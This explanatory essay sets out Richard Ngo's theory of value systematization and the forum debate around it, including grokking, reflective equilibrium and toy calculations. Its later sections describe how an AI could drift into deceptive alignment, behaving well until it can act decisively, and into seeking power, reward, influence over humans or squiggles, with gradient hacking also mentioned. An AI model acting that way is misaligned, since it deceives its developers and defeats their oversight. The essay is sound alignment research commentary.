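# Value systematization: Richard Ngo's account of how an AI's values could become simpler, broader and misaligned

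## What is value systematization?

Value systematization is a proposed process in which the many values of an agent (anything that acts on goals, whether a person or an AI system) become special cases of a few simpler and broader ones. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo put the idea forward in *Value systematization*, a post published on the forum LessWrong on 27 October 2023. In one of his examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by how much they add to overall welfare. They still approve of honesty, since people who can trust one another usually fare better. But they now value it only for its effects, and they lie when a lie would do more good than the truth.

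A thing has terminal value for an agent who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for an agent who wants it as a means to something else, as most people want money. Honesty used to have terminal value for this person, and now has only instrumental value. As a utilitarian, they still tell the truth in ordinary situations, and act differently from before only when lying would do more good.

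Ngo says an agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent its earlier values as examples of other values that are simpler and apply more widely. For example, a person who once valued honesty for its own sake may come to care about welfare more generally. That person still values honesty, but only as one of the many things that tend to promote welfare.

Ngo wanted the idea to fill a gap in arguments about AI risk. Those arguments often assume that an advanced AI will be "coherent", meaning roughly that its choices fit together as if they served one consistent set of goals, or that it will "maximize expected utility". An agent that maximizes expected utility gives every possible outcome a number, multiplies each number by the probability that a given action leads to that outcome, and takes the action with the highest total. It is hard to say what either phrase means for a neural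 network. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical weights until the network's outputs score well, and any goals the network has are somewhere in those weights, not in a table of utilities written by engineers. Ngo therefore starts from an agent with a jumble of values and describes how they could become more coherent. He also thinks this is the most plausible way for AI to acquire far-reaching goals that its makers did not intend.

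Ngo separates three kinds of motivation. Values are concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, such as happiness, freedom or love. Goals are outcomes that put values into practice, like finding a good partner or doing well in a career. Strategies are ways of reaching goals, and an agent will usually discard one that stops working. Ngo doesn't think there is a sharp line between terminal and instrumental motives, and he uses "goals" for the area in between. A commenter asked where honesty belongs, given that someone who holds it as a rule won't tell one lie now for a 10% chance of preventing twenty. (An agent that only wanted fewer lies in the world would tell it, since that would prevent two lies on average.) Ngo replied that honesty is a value insofar as people care about it intrinsically, and that it can also be a strategy, as it is for the utilitarian in his example, who no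 longer values it for its own sake.

### The parallel with beliefs

Ngo models the process on the way people come to explain their existing beliefs with a more general theory. Physicists once treated Newtonian mechanics as the basic account of motion, but now see it as a special case of general relativity that is accurate enough when speeds are low and gravity is weak. Similarly, evolutionary theory let biologists explain most of the animal behaviour they had observed as traits that increased genetic fitness. A more everyday example is having someone explain the rules of a game that had made no sense to watch.

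Ngo counts even forming the concept "cat" after meeting a dozen cats as "low-level systematization". He focuses on high-level systematization, which is more explicit and seems to draw on abstract reasoning. A commenter argued that human brains do all of this constantly, at every level. Ngo replied that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, and that he means whatever those people are doing more of.

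Relativity isn't obviously simpler than Newton's theory, as another commenter pointed out to Ngo. He replied that it should be compared with Newtonian mechanics plus an ad hoc correction for the orbit of Mercury, which differs slightly from what Newton's laws predict. He conceded that the relevant sense of "simpler" is hard to pin down, and was considering an alternative, the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises. For values, he adds that simplicity depends on the agent's world-model, meaning the concepts it already uses to predict the world. "Doing what God wants" is a short description, but it would be a strange value for someone whose picture of the world contains no gods. Ngo leaves open the difficulty that a simple value like maximizing welfare can require very complicated strategies, so an agent that simplifies its values may not end up with a simpler mind overall.

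Ngo summarises value systematization as "grokking values". Grokking is an effect that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking*. They trained a small network on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network got almost all of those problems right within 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the half it had never seen. It had first memorised the answers and only much later learned the rule.

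In 2023 Ngo knew of no example of high-level belief systematization in an AI, and offered grokking as perhaps the nearest thing. He relied on the standard explanation, that training favours simple solutions which generalize, and noted that researchers did not yet fully understand the effect. A month earlier, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) had made that explanation more precise. Suppose a network contains two mechanisms that both fit the training data, one that memorises and one that generalizes. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours whichever mechanism produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. The memorising mechanism needs more weight for every example added to the data and the generalizing one does not, so weight decay should favour the generalizing mechanism above some critical dataset size. The theory also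 implies that a network which has already grokked should return to memorising if training continues on a small enough dataset. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment and called the effect "ungrokking".

Later work has strengthened the evidence. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the whole sequence, from early overfitting to late generalization, occurs in ridge regression, a simple linear model with a penalty on large weights. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tested 384 training configurations on modular arithmetic and followed the weights closely in 20 runs. In all 14 of those runs that had a real delay, the overall size of the weights had shrunk by the time the network generalized, typically to 42% of its size at memorization.

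Something similar happens in small language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For five points of grammar, the models did well first on phrases that had appeared word for word in their training text and only later on phrases that had not. During the lag, the number of bits needed to encode the unseen phrases fell steeply. But that number measures how well a model predicts the phrases, and a model can predict better without its internal workings becoming simpler.

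Under the right conditions, then, networks replace a lookup table with a rule. But the analogy with values is weaker in one important way. When a network groks modular division, the rule gives the same answer as the table on every problem the network had memorised. The utilitarian in Ngo's example abandons some earlier judgments, and would now tell some lies they once condemned.

### Simplicity against conservatism

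A scientist who wants a simpler theory has to keep it in line with the data. Values answer to no data in that sense, and Ngo puts something else in that place: the values and goals the agent already has. He calls the pull towards keeping them conservatism, and treats value systematization as a compromise between conservatism and simplicity. (Why a mind would give up anything it values for the sake of simplicity is a separate and much disputed matter.)

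Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about welfare, a value that accounts for many of those intuitions and still gives an answer where they conflict or give none. Utilitarianism also leads to conclusions that most people find repugnant, so Ngo says it appeals mainly to people who care about simplicity far more than conservatism. One commenter thought that even the comparison with relativity was too generous. They considered utilitarianism only an *attempted* systematization, closer to a theory that the universe is a random jumble, which is simple but turns out to be wrong about nearly everything when worked out in detail.

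Other examples involve giving up less of the original values. A person who cares about family and neighbours may widen their moral circle to include strangers while still loving their family. Ngo also cites moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that human morality rests on five foundations, one of which is a concern with harm and care. He says many Westerners have come to put this foundation first and see the other four as means to it, so they seldom condemn acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody.

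A commenter on Ngo's post quoted *The Righteous Mind*, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes telling people in twelve social groups stories about harmless taboo violations, including one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73%, would tolerate this. They were as likely as anyone else to say that witnessing such acts would bother them, but they didn't treat that feeling as decisive. That fits Ngo's description of a principle overruling older reactions. But Haidt compared groups and did not follow individuals over time, so the students may have grown up with the harm principle and never given up earlier values for it. Ngo also warns against relying too heavily on moral examples, since people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food, and AIs may systematize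 their values much less than humans do.

Ngo gives no formula for the compromise, but a toy calculation shows how it could work. The numbers are invented for illustration. An agent has five moral rules, and each costs 10 units to represent, 50 in all. A single principle that would replace them costs only 15, but it reverses four familiar judgements, and the agent counts each reversal as a loss of *c* units. The principle therefore costs 15 + 4*c* in total, and the agent switches when

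15 + 4*c* < 50, that is, when *c* < 8.75.

If an agent sets *c* at 5, the principle's total is 35 and the agent adopts it. If *c* is 10, the total is 55 and the agent keeps its rules. The two agents differ only in how much weight they give to abandoning a familiar judgement. The number of rules matters as well. If the principle replaced only three of them (30 units) and still reversed four judgements, the agent would switch only when *c* was below 3.75. This is similar to the critical dataset size in grokking, where the general solution is favoured once it can replace enough memorised examples.

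An agent can also adopt the principle and add exceptions. If each exception adds 6 units, the principle with all four exceptions totals 39. The conservative agent with *c* at 10 should prefer this to both its old rules and the bare principle, so a strong attachment to old judgements can leave an agent partly systematized.

Philosophers have studied a close relative of this trade-off for decades under the name of reflective equilibrium. As Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) recount in *Reflective equilibrium*, Nelson Goodman proposed the method and John Rawls named it: a thinker begins with some commitments, looks for principles that systematize them, and adjusts each to the other until they fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, gave the method a formula, which scores a combination of commitments and theory as

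score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

where the weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to one. Account measures how well the theory agrees with the current commitments. Systematicity rises when fewer principles yield more conclusions, and faithfulness falls with every initial commitment that the thinker denies or drops. The last two correspond roughly to Ngo's simplicity and conservatism. Brun and colleagues also describe simulations by Andreas Freivogel, who used this model and found that agents with different starting views seldom arrived at the same final one, although their views did tend to move closer together. A shared taste for systematic theories doesn't by itself fix where a mind ends up.

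The formula always measures faithfulness against the commitments the thinker began with, whereas Ngo's conservatism protects the values the agent has now. This difference could matter a good deal, because under Ngo's account an agent that changed in small steps, each acceptable to it at the time, might end up with values very different from those it started with.

### Value concretization

The same two pressures can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources in general, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns as much reward as valuing resources. If "acquiring money" is the simpler value to represent, the broad value may fade during this training and leave only the narrow one. Something similar happens to people who set out to do good in general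 and end up devoted to one cause, or who want friendship in general and over the years come to value a few particular friends.

Ngo thinks concretization could work against deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves as its developers want so that it can pursue some other goal later. Keeping a goal that hardly ever affects what the AI does is inefficient, and being motivated directly by human values might be simpler.

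Concretization can also follow systematization. If an agent with *N* values merges *N* − 1 of them into one, the leftover value now looks disproportionately complex, and Ngo suggests that the agent may discard it. In the toy calculation, a sixth rule that the principle doesn't cover would account for 10 of 60 units of complexity before the merger and 10 of 25 after it. But dropping the rule saves 10 units either way, so if the units simply add up, the merger gives the agent no new reason to drop it. The argument requires the leftover value to add more complexity once it is alone. That could well happen, because an agent with six duties needs a way to weigh them against each other. The complexity of that machinery is shared among all six duties at first, but once five have merged into a single principle, the agent maintains it only for the sixth.

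## Why would a mind replace its values with simpler ones?

An agent that cares about X, Y and Z may notice that a single value, W, would generate all three. It isn't obvious why this should make the agent care about W. If it wants X, Y and Z for their own sake, W is at most a handy summary of them. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, made this objection in the comments on *Value systematization*. Ruthenis had once sketched almost the same theory as Ngo's but had since moved away from it.

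Ruthenis allowed that an agent might use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but thought it would keep checking that W still led to X, Y and Z. For W to replace them, the agent would need a separate drive to systematize, strong enough to override whole groups of its other values, and Ruthenis saw no good reason to expect one. Ruthenis also didn't think that training algorithms could explain value systematization. We know of it from humans, whose brains don't learn the way neural networks do, and people seem to systematize their values mainly when they do moral philosophy.

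### Values translated up a hierarchy

Ruthenis's alternative starts from the fact that we can model the world at several levels of detail. Atoms make up molecules, and people make up social groups, which make up countries. Each level has far fewer variables than the one below it. An agent whose values concern one level can work out what they imply at the next level up by taking an average:

u′(high-level state) = E[u(low-level state) | high-level state].

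Here *u* is the value the agent puts on a detailed state of the world. E stands for expected value, an average weighted by probability, and the vertical bar means "given". So *u*′ is the value the agent expects when it knows only the broad picture.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cares only about the total happiness of two friends, Alice and Bob. The agent expects Alice's happiness to be 0.9 and Bob's 0.7 if their town prospers, for a total of 1.6. If the town doesn't prosper, the agent expects 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 0.7. Prosperity therefore has a derived value of 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. An agent that often thinks about the town's economy can store that number instead of working out how every policy would affect its friends.

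The 0.9 depends entirely on Alice and Bob. If Bob moves away and the town's fortunes no longer affect him, it falls to 0.5, and if Alice leaves too, it falls to zero. Or suppose the council proposes a scheme that is certain to make the town prosper but will demolish the friends' street, leaving them at 0.3 and 0.2. By the stored number, the scheme is worth 0.9 more than letting the town stagnate, so an agent that has come to value prosperity for itself accepts it. But the scheme yields only 0.5 under the original values, instead of 0.7, so an agent that remembers where the number came from rejects it.

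Ruthenis thinks that humans often forget the shortcut is only a shortcut, though an ideal agent never would. The more someone reasons about large groups, the more the shortcut comes to feel like a value in its own right. Ruthenis thinks a person might drift this way from deontology, a morality of rules and duties, to utilitarianism. Several specific values can also merge into a broader one, as when liking Alice and liking Bob become liking people. Eventually a single value may remain, such as human flourishing. Value concretization would be the same process in reverse, from broad values to specific ones.

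### Values with gaps in them

Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect model of the world could care about everyone's welfare purely as a means to the happiness of two friends. But no real agent has such a model, and he thought that learning a higher-level idea often changes the lower-level ones. For example, before Darwin, people's vague notion that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings was mixed up with their theology. Darwin's theory led people to realize that this notion had never quite made sense, and they changed it.

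Ngo thinks values change in a similar way. Someone with two moral rules that sometimes conflict has no way to choose between them when they do, and may also be unsure what a rule covers, such as what counts as a lie. A more general principle can settle both questions. An agent can keep its old values and put up with their gaps, or adopt simpler values and accept that the old ones may change a lot. Ngo expects highly capable minds to have ways to find and correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

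Ruthenis replied that people with conflicting duties hesitate rather than freeze, and then choose as if they scored every option against each rule and acted on the total. Ngo called this a plainly wrong model of deontologists, whose rules often support lines of reasoning that lead to different answers. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. Many people say it is right to pull a lever that diverts the trolley towards one person and wrong to push someone onto the track, yet they may also say that using a lever is morally no different from using your hands.

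Ruthenis answered that any rule can still be turned into a score. One can treat the rule as a prediction of how likely the person is to take each action, then convert those probabilities into utilities, for example by taking their logarithms. Ngo replied that this only moves the gap, because the result in a conflict depends very sensitively on numbers that could easily have been different.

For example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person's honesty rule gives lying a probability of 1 in 1,000, and their loyalty rule gives betraying a friend the same probability. If they must do one or the other, the scores tie. A second person has the same rules, except that lying gets 1 in 10,000, so they betray the friend. A third person has the first person's rules, except that betrayal gets 1 in 10,000, so they lie. You could hardly tell these three people apart in daily life, because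 all of them nearly always tell the truth and stand by their friends.

So Ngo seems right that ordinary rules leave hard cases open, but that alone doesn't give a mind a reason to want *simpler* values. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why a conflict between values needs fixing at all, since people often act on whichever value feels stronger. Someone else suggested that a mind could add a special case, such as "in this situation, loyalty beats honesty". Adding many such exceptions would make the rules more fine-grained.

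That commenter compared this to the chess player Josh Waitzkin's account of becoming an expert. A beginner learns a fixed value for each piece. Later the player finds that rooks work better with bishops than with knights, and that a piece's power depends on everything around it. The player's preferences become better defined but also more complicated. A general principle has a clearer advantage when an agent meets new kinds of situations, because the agent won't have exceptions ready for them.

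### Changing a value or discovering it

Ruthenis had earlier used an example about friendship. Ngo pointed out that many students with strong political beliefs come to feel differently about friends who disagree, and Ruthenis conceded that people were too messy to use. To isolate the disagreement, Ruthenis tried a deliberately mundane example. In it, an agent wants a certain gear in a huge machine to turn once a minute, and later learns what that gear does for the machine as a whole. Ruthenis asked why the agent should now want anything different, since it already understood the gear itself correctly.

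Ngo listed several ways it could. The gear might wear down, and the agent would have to decide what counts as the same gear. Or the agent might learn about relativity and find that the rate of turning depends on the observer. It might also discover that it had really been thinking of "the gear that drives the piston", which is a different gear from the one it had pictured. Ruthenis thought all of these involved correcting the agent's picture of the world. For example, if you are about to send a friend money and find you have the wrong account number, you send it to the right account, and your feelings about your friend stay the same.

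Ngo then gave a case in which an agent's values change without any mistake. The agent cares about one particular gear, which happens to drive the piston. Later it cares that whichever gear drives the piston keeps turning, and it doesn't mind if someone replaces the original with a copy. A preference for simpler values could lead to this switch. If the gear repairs itself by constantly taking on new atoms, there is no clear line between this gear and another, while "the gear that moves the piston" might have a clear definition.

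Ruthenis called this "value reflection, rather than a value change". On this view, the agent can't inspect its values directly, so it can only guess what they are. It had guessed that it cared about the particular gear, and considering a swap made it revise that guess.

One way to decide between the two descriptions is to ask how the agent would have reacted if someone had swapped the gears before it had thought about the matter. If it would have been content, it already cared about the function and has only learned something about itself. If it would have demanded the old gear back, its value has probably changed. The agent may also have had no answer until thinking about the question created one, which is closest to what Ngo says about underdefined values.

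The same test works for the honest person who becomes a utilitarian. They may have had no settled view about cases where honesty conflicts with loyalty, and there the new principle fills a gap. But they would also now tell some useful lies that they would once have firmly refused to tell. It is hard to describe that change as merely finding out what they valued all along. Gaps can't explain it either, because their old value clearly ruled out those lies.

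For such cases Ngo needs his other premise, that the agent cares about simplicity for its own sake. Otherwise it could apply the principle to the open cases and keep its old judgements as exceptions. He thinks most agents do value simplicity strongly. Ruthenis accepted that such a preference would produce systematization, but pointed out that it has to be stronger than the values it overturns, and that "the simplest values are no values". Ruthenis also doubted that this preference is especially strong even in humans. People sometimes leave a difficult partner for one who is easier to get along with, but most values don't develop like that.

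By the end, each accepted that the other had described a real process, but they still disagreed about which process matters more. Ngo granted that stored shortcuts can look like systematized values when an agent forgets to update them, but added that the shortcuts can also be more complicated than the values behind them.

### What the human cases can support

If Ngo is right about the preference for simplicity, people who adopt moral theories should be the best place to see it. Dai had written about the same tendency in an older post, under the name "moral simplification", and he offered four possible explanations for it:

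- People want to reason explicitly about their values, so they have to put them into words or symbols, and human reasoning can only handle a simplified version.
- Moral philosophy is partly a game of status, in which theorists score points for simplicity and for agreeing with many common intuitions.
- In everyday life people compete to show that they hold the values their community approves of, which is easier if those values are plain and not too complex.
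- A taste for simplicity works very well for beliefs, and people instinctively carry it over to values, where it may not make sense.

The two social explanations would account for what people profess better than for what they want. Dai wasn't sure how any of the four applied to AI. The first might apply to a system that has to write out its reasons. The fourth is the most useful to Ngo, since developers train AI systems to find general patterns, and that habit might spread from beliefs to values. But this explanation would also make systematization look more like an error than a correction. Dai had earlier made a similar suggestion, that when most of our intuitions fit a pattern, we tend to treat the few that don't as mistakes. That makes sense for intuitions about the areas of shapes, which can be factually wrong.

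Dai also rejected Ngo's remark that morality begins with systematizing, when people extend concern for their own welfare to the welfare of others. He thought children learn concern for others through teaching, and later through social rewards and punishments. He found systematizing more plausible as an explanation of how people then extend that concern beyond their family or community.

Jonathan Haidt's interviews suggest that the habit is partly cultural. Besides the University of Pennsylvania students, he interviewed working-class adults outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, a few blocks from the campus. When they said someone in a story had done wrong, he asked them why. The students had answered this question easily, but the working-class adults often paused for a long time and stared at him in disbelief, as if no one should need an explanation.

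*Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, the comment that quotes these interviews, proposes that people learned to systematize their beliefs from scientific thinking and then applied the habit to their values. It also quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that religious fundamentalism is similarly modern because it supplies justifications for customs that people used to follow without any. If this is right, the habit of systematizing values may come from certain cultures rather than from intelligence itself. An AI could still learn it from what people in those cultures have written.

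Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that there is any special process to explain. He drew on predictive processing, the theory that the brain runs models at many levels, each adjusted to balance prediction errors from the more concrete levels below and the more abstract ones above. For example, a sensation of cold and a fixed expectation about body temperature give rise to a general goal of staying warm, and then to goals about clothing. He thought it more worthwhile to study how people keep this hierarchy mostly stable. Ngo replied that some people systematize far more than others, but Kulveit wasn't persuaded. Even Thomas Jefferson's words about inalienable rights sounded to him more like a phrase that resonated with people than the result of a lot of abstract reasoning.

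He was also suspicious of people who call themselves hardcore utilitarians. Many seemed to him to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights and sometimes suppresses their other parts. Another commenter compared a person's stated principles to a map and their values to the territory. You can follow the map when the two conflict, but you will probably feel bad afterwards because the old values are still there.

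A later essay, tsvibt's *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), gives some support to this by arguing that human values don't consist of one piece of brain matter, one concept or one plan. For example, you may feel warmth on meeting an old friend, but the feeling can fade quickly because nothing draws you back into your old habits together. If a value is spread through a mind in this way, adopting a new principle would replace very little of it. The friendship example also shows that most of a value can disappear while a feeling remains, so lingering guilt about lying doesn't prove that someone is as honest as before. tsvibt makes the claim only about humans as they are now, and leaves open whether a more coherent mind would keep its values more separate from the rest of its thinking.

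You would expect Haidt's students to tolerate the chicken story whether the harm principle had become their main value or governed only what they said. To tell which is true, you would have to watch what people do when following the principle means giving something up. A utilitarian who actually tells the useful lie has changed in a way that matters to other people, whatever the utilitarian feels about it later.

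### Pressures inside a neural network

Ruthenis's original question, why an agent would choose to rewrite itself, applies less to a network in training, because the network doesn't choose how it changes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in whatever direction improves the network's score. If a simpler value scores just as well and the method favours simplicity, the network's values could change without any decision by the network. Ruthenis dismissed such explanations because our examples of systematization come from humans. That is a good reason not to treat human moral philosophers as evidence about gradient descent, but it doesn't show that gradient descent can't simplify a network's values.

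In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggested several reasons a network might be conservative. The most basic is that gradient descent takes small steps, so the network's representations of its values should change slowly. But he warned that how far the weights have moved is probably a poor measure of conservatism. A network could keep nearly all its goals and change only which of them it pursues as ends and which as means. He would prefer to measure the change in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that work together to cause a given output.

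Early layers may also be harder to change than later ones. The training signal passes backwards through the network and can shrink at every layer. If it halved each time, only about a millionth of it would remain after 20 layers. Core values stored in the early layers might then survive while later layers changed. Most large networks now have connections that let the signal skip layers, which weakens this effect. Developers might also deliberately make a model's core harder to change, for example by using smaller training steps, since a model whose core often shifted would be unreliable.

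Ngo pointed to gradient descent's known bias towards simple solutions, which developers often strengthen with weight decay. He expected them to add more pressures towards simplicity, because such pressures help a model apply its beliefs and skills to new tasks. A model's reasoning might also favour simplicity. If developers reward a model for accurately describing what it intends to do before acting, it may come to favour intentions that it can state and justify quickly. Further training could then build those intentions into its weights.

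These are all guesses about the direction of the pull on values, not its strength. Weight decay, for instance, acts on the whole network rather than on values alone. A commenter thought that training heads for something like the smallest set of circuits for the entire system, which would usually include some ready-made answers and needn't be fully systematized. Ngo once framed the issue as a tradeoff between simplicity and speed, because a utilitarian who worked everything out from first principles would be very slow. He changed his mind because a utilitarian can store useful rules and follow them most of the time. Unsystematized values can also be slow to use, as when religious scholars argue endlessly over how each rule applies to modern life.

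The same commenter accepted Ngo's theory as a description of what training does to values, but not of what happens when an AI reflects on its values and changes them itself. Ngo asked why not, since the theory seems to describe humans who reflect. The commenter replied that an AI which suddenly gained the ability to modify itself might change in idiosyncratic ways, without the guardrails humans have. You could call the result systematization, but gradient descent would no longer explain it. Another commenter added that even ordinary fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower data, may change a model in ways we can't predict by imagining a person who has read some new articles.

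In intermediate cases, a model's own thinking affects its training. Ngo suggested that a model might reason about how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and that gradient descent might then turn its conclusions into lasting values. The model might even do this deliberately, which researchers call gradient hacking. Ngo said that, in general, this would probably take an understanding of neural networks far beyond what humans have, but not in every case. As an example, he said that if he decided to think about strawberries all day every day, he would expect his values to become more strawberry-related after a while.

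But Ruthenis's question applies in full when an AI changes itself by choice, because the AI could refuse. The theory that Ruthenis had given up contains one possible answer. Early in training, a network has only a collection of habits, each of which helps with the training objective in certain situations. Once it can reason abstractly, it would do better with a goal to reason towards. But it may have no concept of the real objective, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genetic fitness. A weighted combination of its habits is a fairly good substitute for that objective, though no single habit is. Training might therefore give the network an overriding drive to work out what all its habits are for, and to pursue that.

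Gradient descent would then have created the drive that Ruthenis found missing from Ngo's account, and the AI would still have this drive when it began to modify itself. Ruthenis finds this story plausible but "highly convoluted", and thinks the hierarchy of abstractions makes it unnecessary. An AI with such a drive could also end up misaligned, because its habits are an imperfect guide to the objective and it may misinterpret them.

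## What goals would an AI end up with, and how far would the process go?

If an AI simplifies its values, the goals it ends up with depend partly on the values it started with. In *Value systematization*, Ngo expects an advanced AI's first values to stay close to what earned it reward in training. Users generally approve of some of these values, such as obedience, reliability and honesty. They approve of others, such as curiosity or coordinating with other AIs, only in some contexts. People also dislike some values but often reward them by mistake. For example, someone who can't check an answer may reward an AI for appearing trustworthy when it isn't.

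Ngo expects an AI with this mixture to behave acceptably at first. A sudden grab for power would conflict with many of its values at once, and the bad values would mostly show themselves in cases that matter little to the good ones. He worries about what happens when some of these values merge and the good ones lose influence. He gives six possibilities:

| Early values | What they might merge into |
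| --- | --- |
| Emotional connections with humans, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over humans |
| Curiosity, access to more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in some idealized setting |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
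| Getting high reward | Maximizing some kind of molecular squiggle |

Ngo gives benevolence and serving a human's idealized wishes as examples of helpful systematization. But obedience can lead to a good or bad outcome, depending on what it merges with. You couldn't tell which by checking that an AI was obedient, and Ngo says the process seems hard to predict or detect.

Power is an odd item on this list because it helps with nearly any goal. An AI could seek it only as a means, and then we wouldn't need value systematization to explain why. But an AI that earned reward for gathering resources in thousands of tasks might come to want them for their own sake, as some people do with money. Unlike an AI that valued power itself, one that wanted it only as a means would hand it over to anyone better placed to achieve its goal.

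### Deception and reward

Ngo thinks an AI could come to deceive its developers fairly gradually, although people tend to describe deceptive alignment as all or nothing. Suppose an AI starts out valuing good behaviour for its own sake, then adopts a broader goal that good behaviour happens to serve. To become deceptive, it only has to decide to keep behaving as before until it can do something more decisive, and its concept of good behaviour may hardly change.

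A new situation might also set off the process. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and only thinks seriously about what to do with power after winning the election. He prefers to describe such an AI as mostly aligned at first and then increasingly misaligned, rather than as deceptive all along. Meanwhile, value concretization could keep pulling it back towards alignment.

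An AI might also come to value reward itself. Completing tasks and hiding mistakes both tend to earn high reward, so an AI that understands how its training works could merge these aims into a desire for reward. That value is very simple during training, but it is unclear how the AI would act on it once training ends and rewards stop. Ngo therefore expects further systematization to favour values that still make sense after training.

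The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested a way around this. An AI could care about reward only if the current episode ends up in its training data. Ngo thinks this condition is too messy to last. Whether an episode ends up in the data might depend on what the AI does in it, and developers might be training several versions of the model at once. An AI with strong evidence that it isn't in training would also have to work out how to get reward in some bizarre and unlikely world, like a person in a surreal dream deciding what to do if it is all real. These are good reasons to think the value has gaps, but Ngo still has to assume that the AI would change its values to close them. It might fall back on habits instead.

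### The case for squiggle maximizers

The most extreme outcome on Ngo's list comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky says his "paperclip maximizer" was an AI that developed, by itself, a desire for molecules shaped like paperclips, though people often take it to be an AI that someone told to make paperclips. He now talks instead about a squiggle maximizer, which would fill the universe with some small pattern that is worthless to humans. In July 2024 Ngo tried to put Yudkowsky's reasoning into his own terms, without claiming that either of them would endorse the result.

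Ngo's argument starts from the idea that intelligence is roughly the ability to find and use patterns. Patterns allow shorter descriptions. For example, a mind that recognizes a cat in a photograph can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. So an AI that becomes vastly more intelligent should compress its representations a great deal, whether through training, its own reasoning or a method nobody has invented yet.

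Ngo then suggests that the simplest goals to represent would be decomposable, meaning that an agent can score many small pieces of the world separately and add up the results. An agent could count squiggles region by region, but it couldn't score justice this way, because whether one person has a fair share depends on what everyone else has.

The simplest goals should also be broad in scope. An AI with the goal "make as many squiggles as possible in this room" would need to know exactly where the room ends, including whether an open doorway is part of it. "On this planet" has a clearer boundary, and "in our lightcone", which here means everything that a signal sent from Earth could ever reach, has a clearer one still.

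If the compression continues and includes goals, an AI's goals should converge on something like making squiggles. Training might not prevent this, even though making squiggles earns no reward, because an AI that understood its situation could behave well in order to make squiggles later. Its behaviour would then hardly depend on which far-reaching goal it had, so a pressure towards simplicity could keep simplifying the goal while the AI continued to behave perfectly.

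In 2023 Ngo had suggested nearly the opposite, that a pressure towards simplicity might remove the hidden goal. Which is more likely depends on what the AI has to store. Suppose, with invented numbers, that caring directly about human values takes 40 units of storage, while a hidden goal takes 20 and the reasoning that leads from it to good behaviour takes 30. The hidden goal and the reasoning take 50 units together, so an AI that cared directly about human values would be simpler.

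But a capable assistant already has a detailed idea of what its developers want, so it might need only 5 units of extra reasoning. Deception would then need 25 units in total, or 7 if a 2-unit squiggle goal replaced the hidden goal. The same knowledge should also reduce the units needed to care about human values, because the AI can refer to concepts it already has. If that number fell from 40 to 6, sincerity would again need the fewest units. So we can't predict which way such an AI would drift from a general pressure towards simplicity alone.

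Ngo again uses utilitarianism as a human parallel. Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. Some count a list of different goods, which keeps much of what people ordinarily value. Others count whatever people prefer, which is simpler but gives weight to preferences that seem meaningless. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure. The most extreme don't mind whether humans are the ones who feel it, and talk about filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible.

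Hedonium would look a lot like squiggles to most other people. Ngo finds it somewhat worrying that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism seems to correlate with intelligence. A commenter wondered whether these philosophers really want hedonium, since they may still listen to complex music and raise families.

*Value systematization* gives some of Ngo's own reasons to doubt that an AI would end up valuing squiggles. An AI would start with goals related to its training tasks, and squiggles would seem alien and undesirable to it. If it were anywhere near as conservative as a human, it would hesitate to change its goals so much. Ngo expected early advanced AIs to be more conservative than humans, because brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial networks and so need simplicity more.

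He also doubted that the simplest values would be about anything as small as molecules, because even a superintelligent AI would think about the world at many scales. "Maximizing power" could be fairly simple for it to represent, and "maximizing human flourishing" might not be much more complex. A description of a human in terms of atoms would be enormous, but an AI that already has the concept "human" doesn't need one. To end up valuing squiggles, the AI would have to prefer concepts that are fundamental in physics, not just values that are short to state.

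### Does a shorter description change the goal?

One commenter accepted that a more intelligent AI would describe its goals more briefly, but denied that this would change them. For example, an AI might have to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the whole numbers between 1 and 10. Later it gets better concepts and realizes that it has to choose an even number. The new description is shorter, but the AI will still accept the same answers.

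The two descriptions lead to different choices if someone adds 11 and 12 to the options. An AI with the old list has no reason to choose 12, while an AI with the rule will accept it. So compression can leave a goal unchanged in familiar cases but extend it to new ones, and an AI that became much more powerful would face many new cases.

Ngo replied that some goals can't stay the same when the concepts behind them change. Suppose someone who thinks the earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that it is round. To keep the goal, they would have to plan around a hypothetical world in which physics is wrong and governments have faked the photographs from space. It would be much simpler to adapt the goal, for example to going into space or reaching one of the poles. Several old goals could turn into the same new one.

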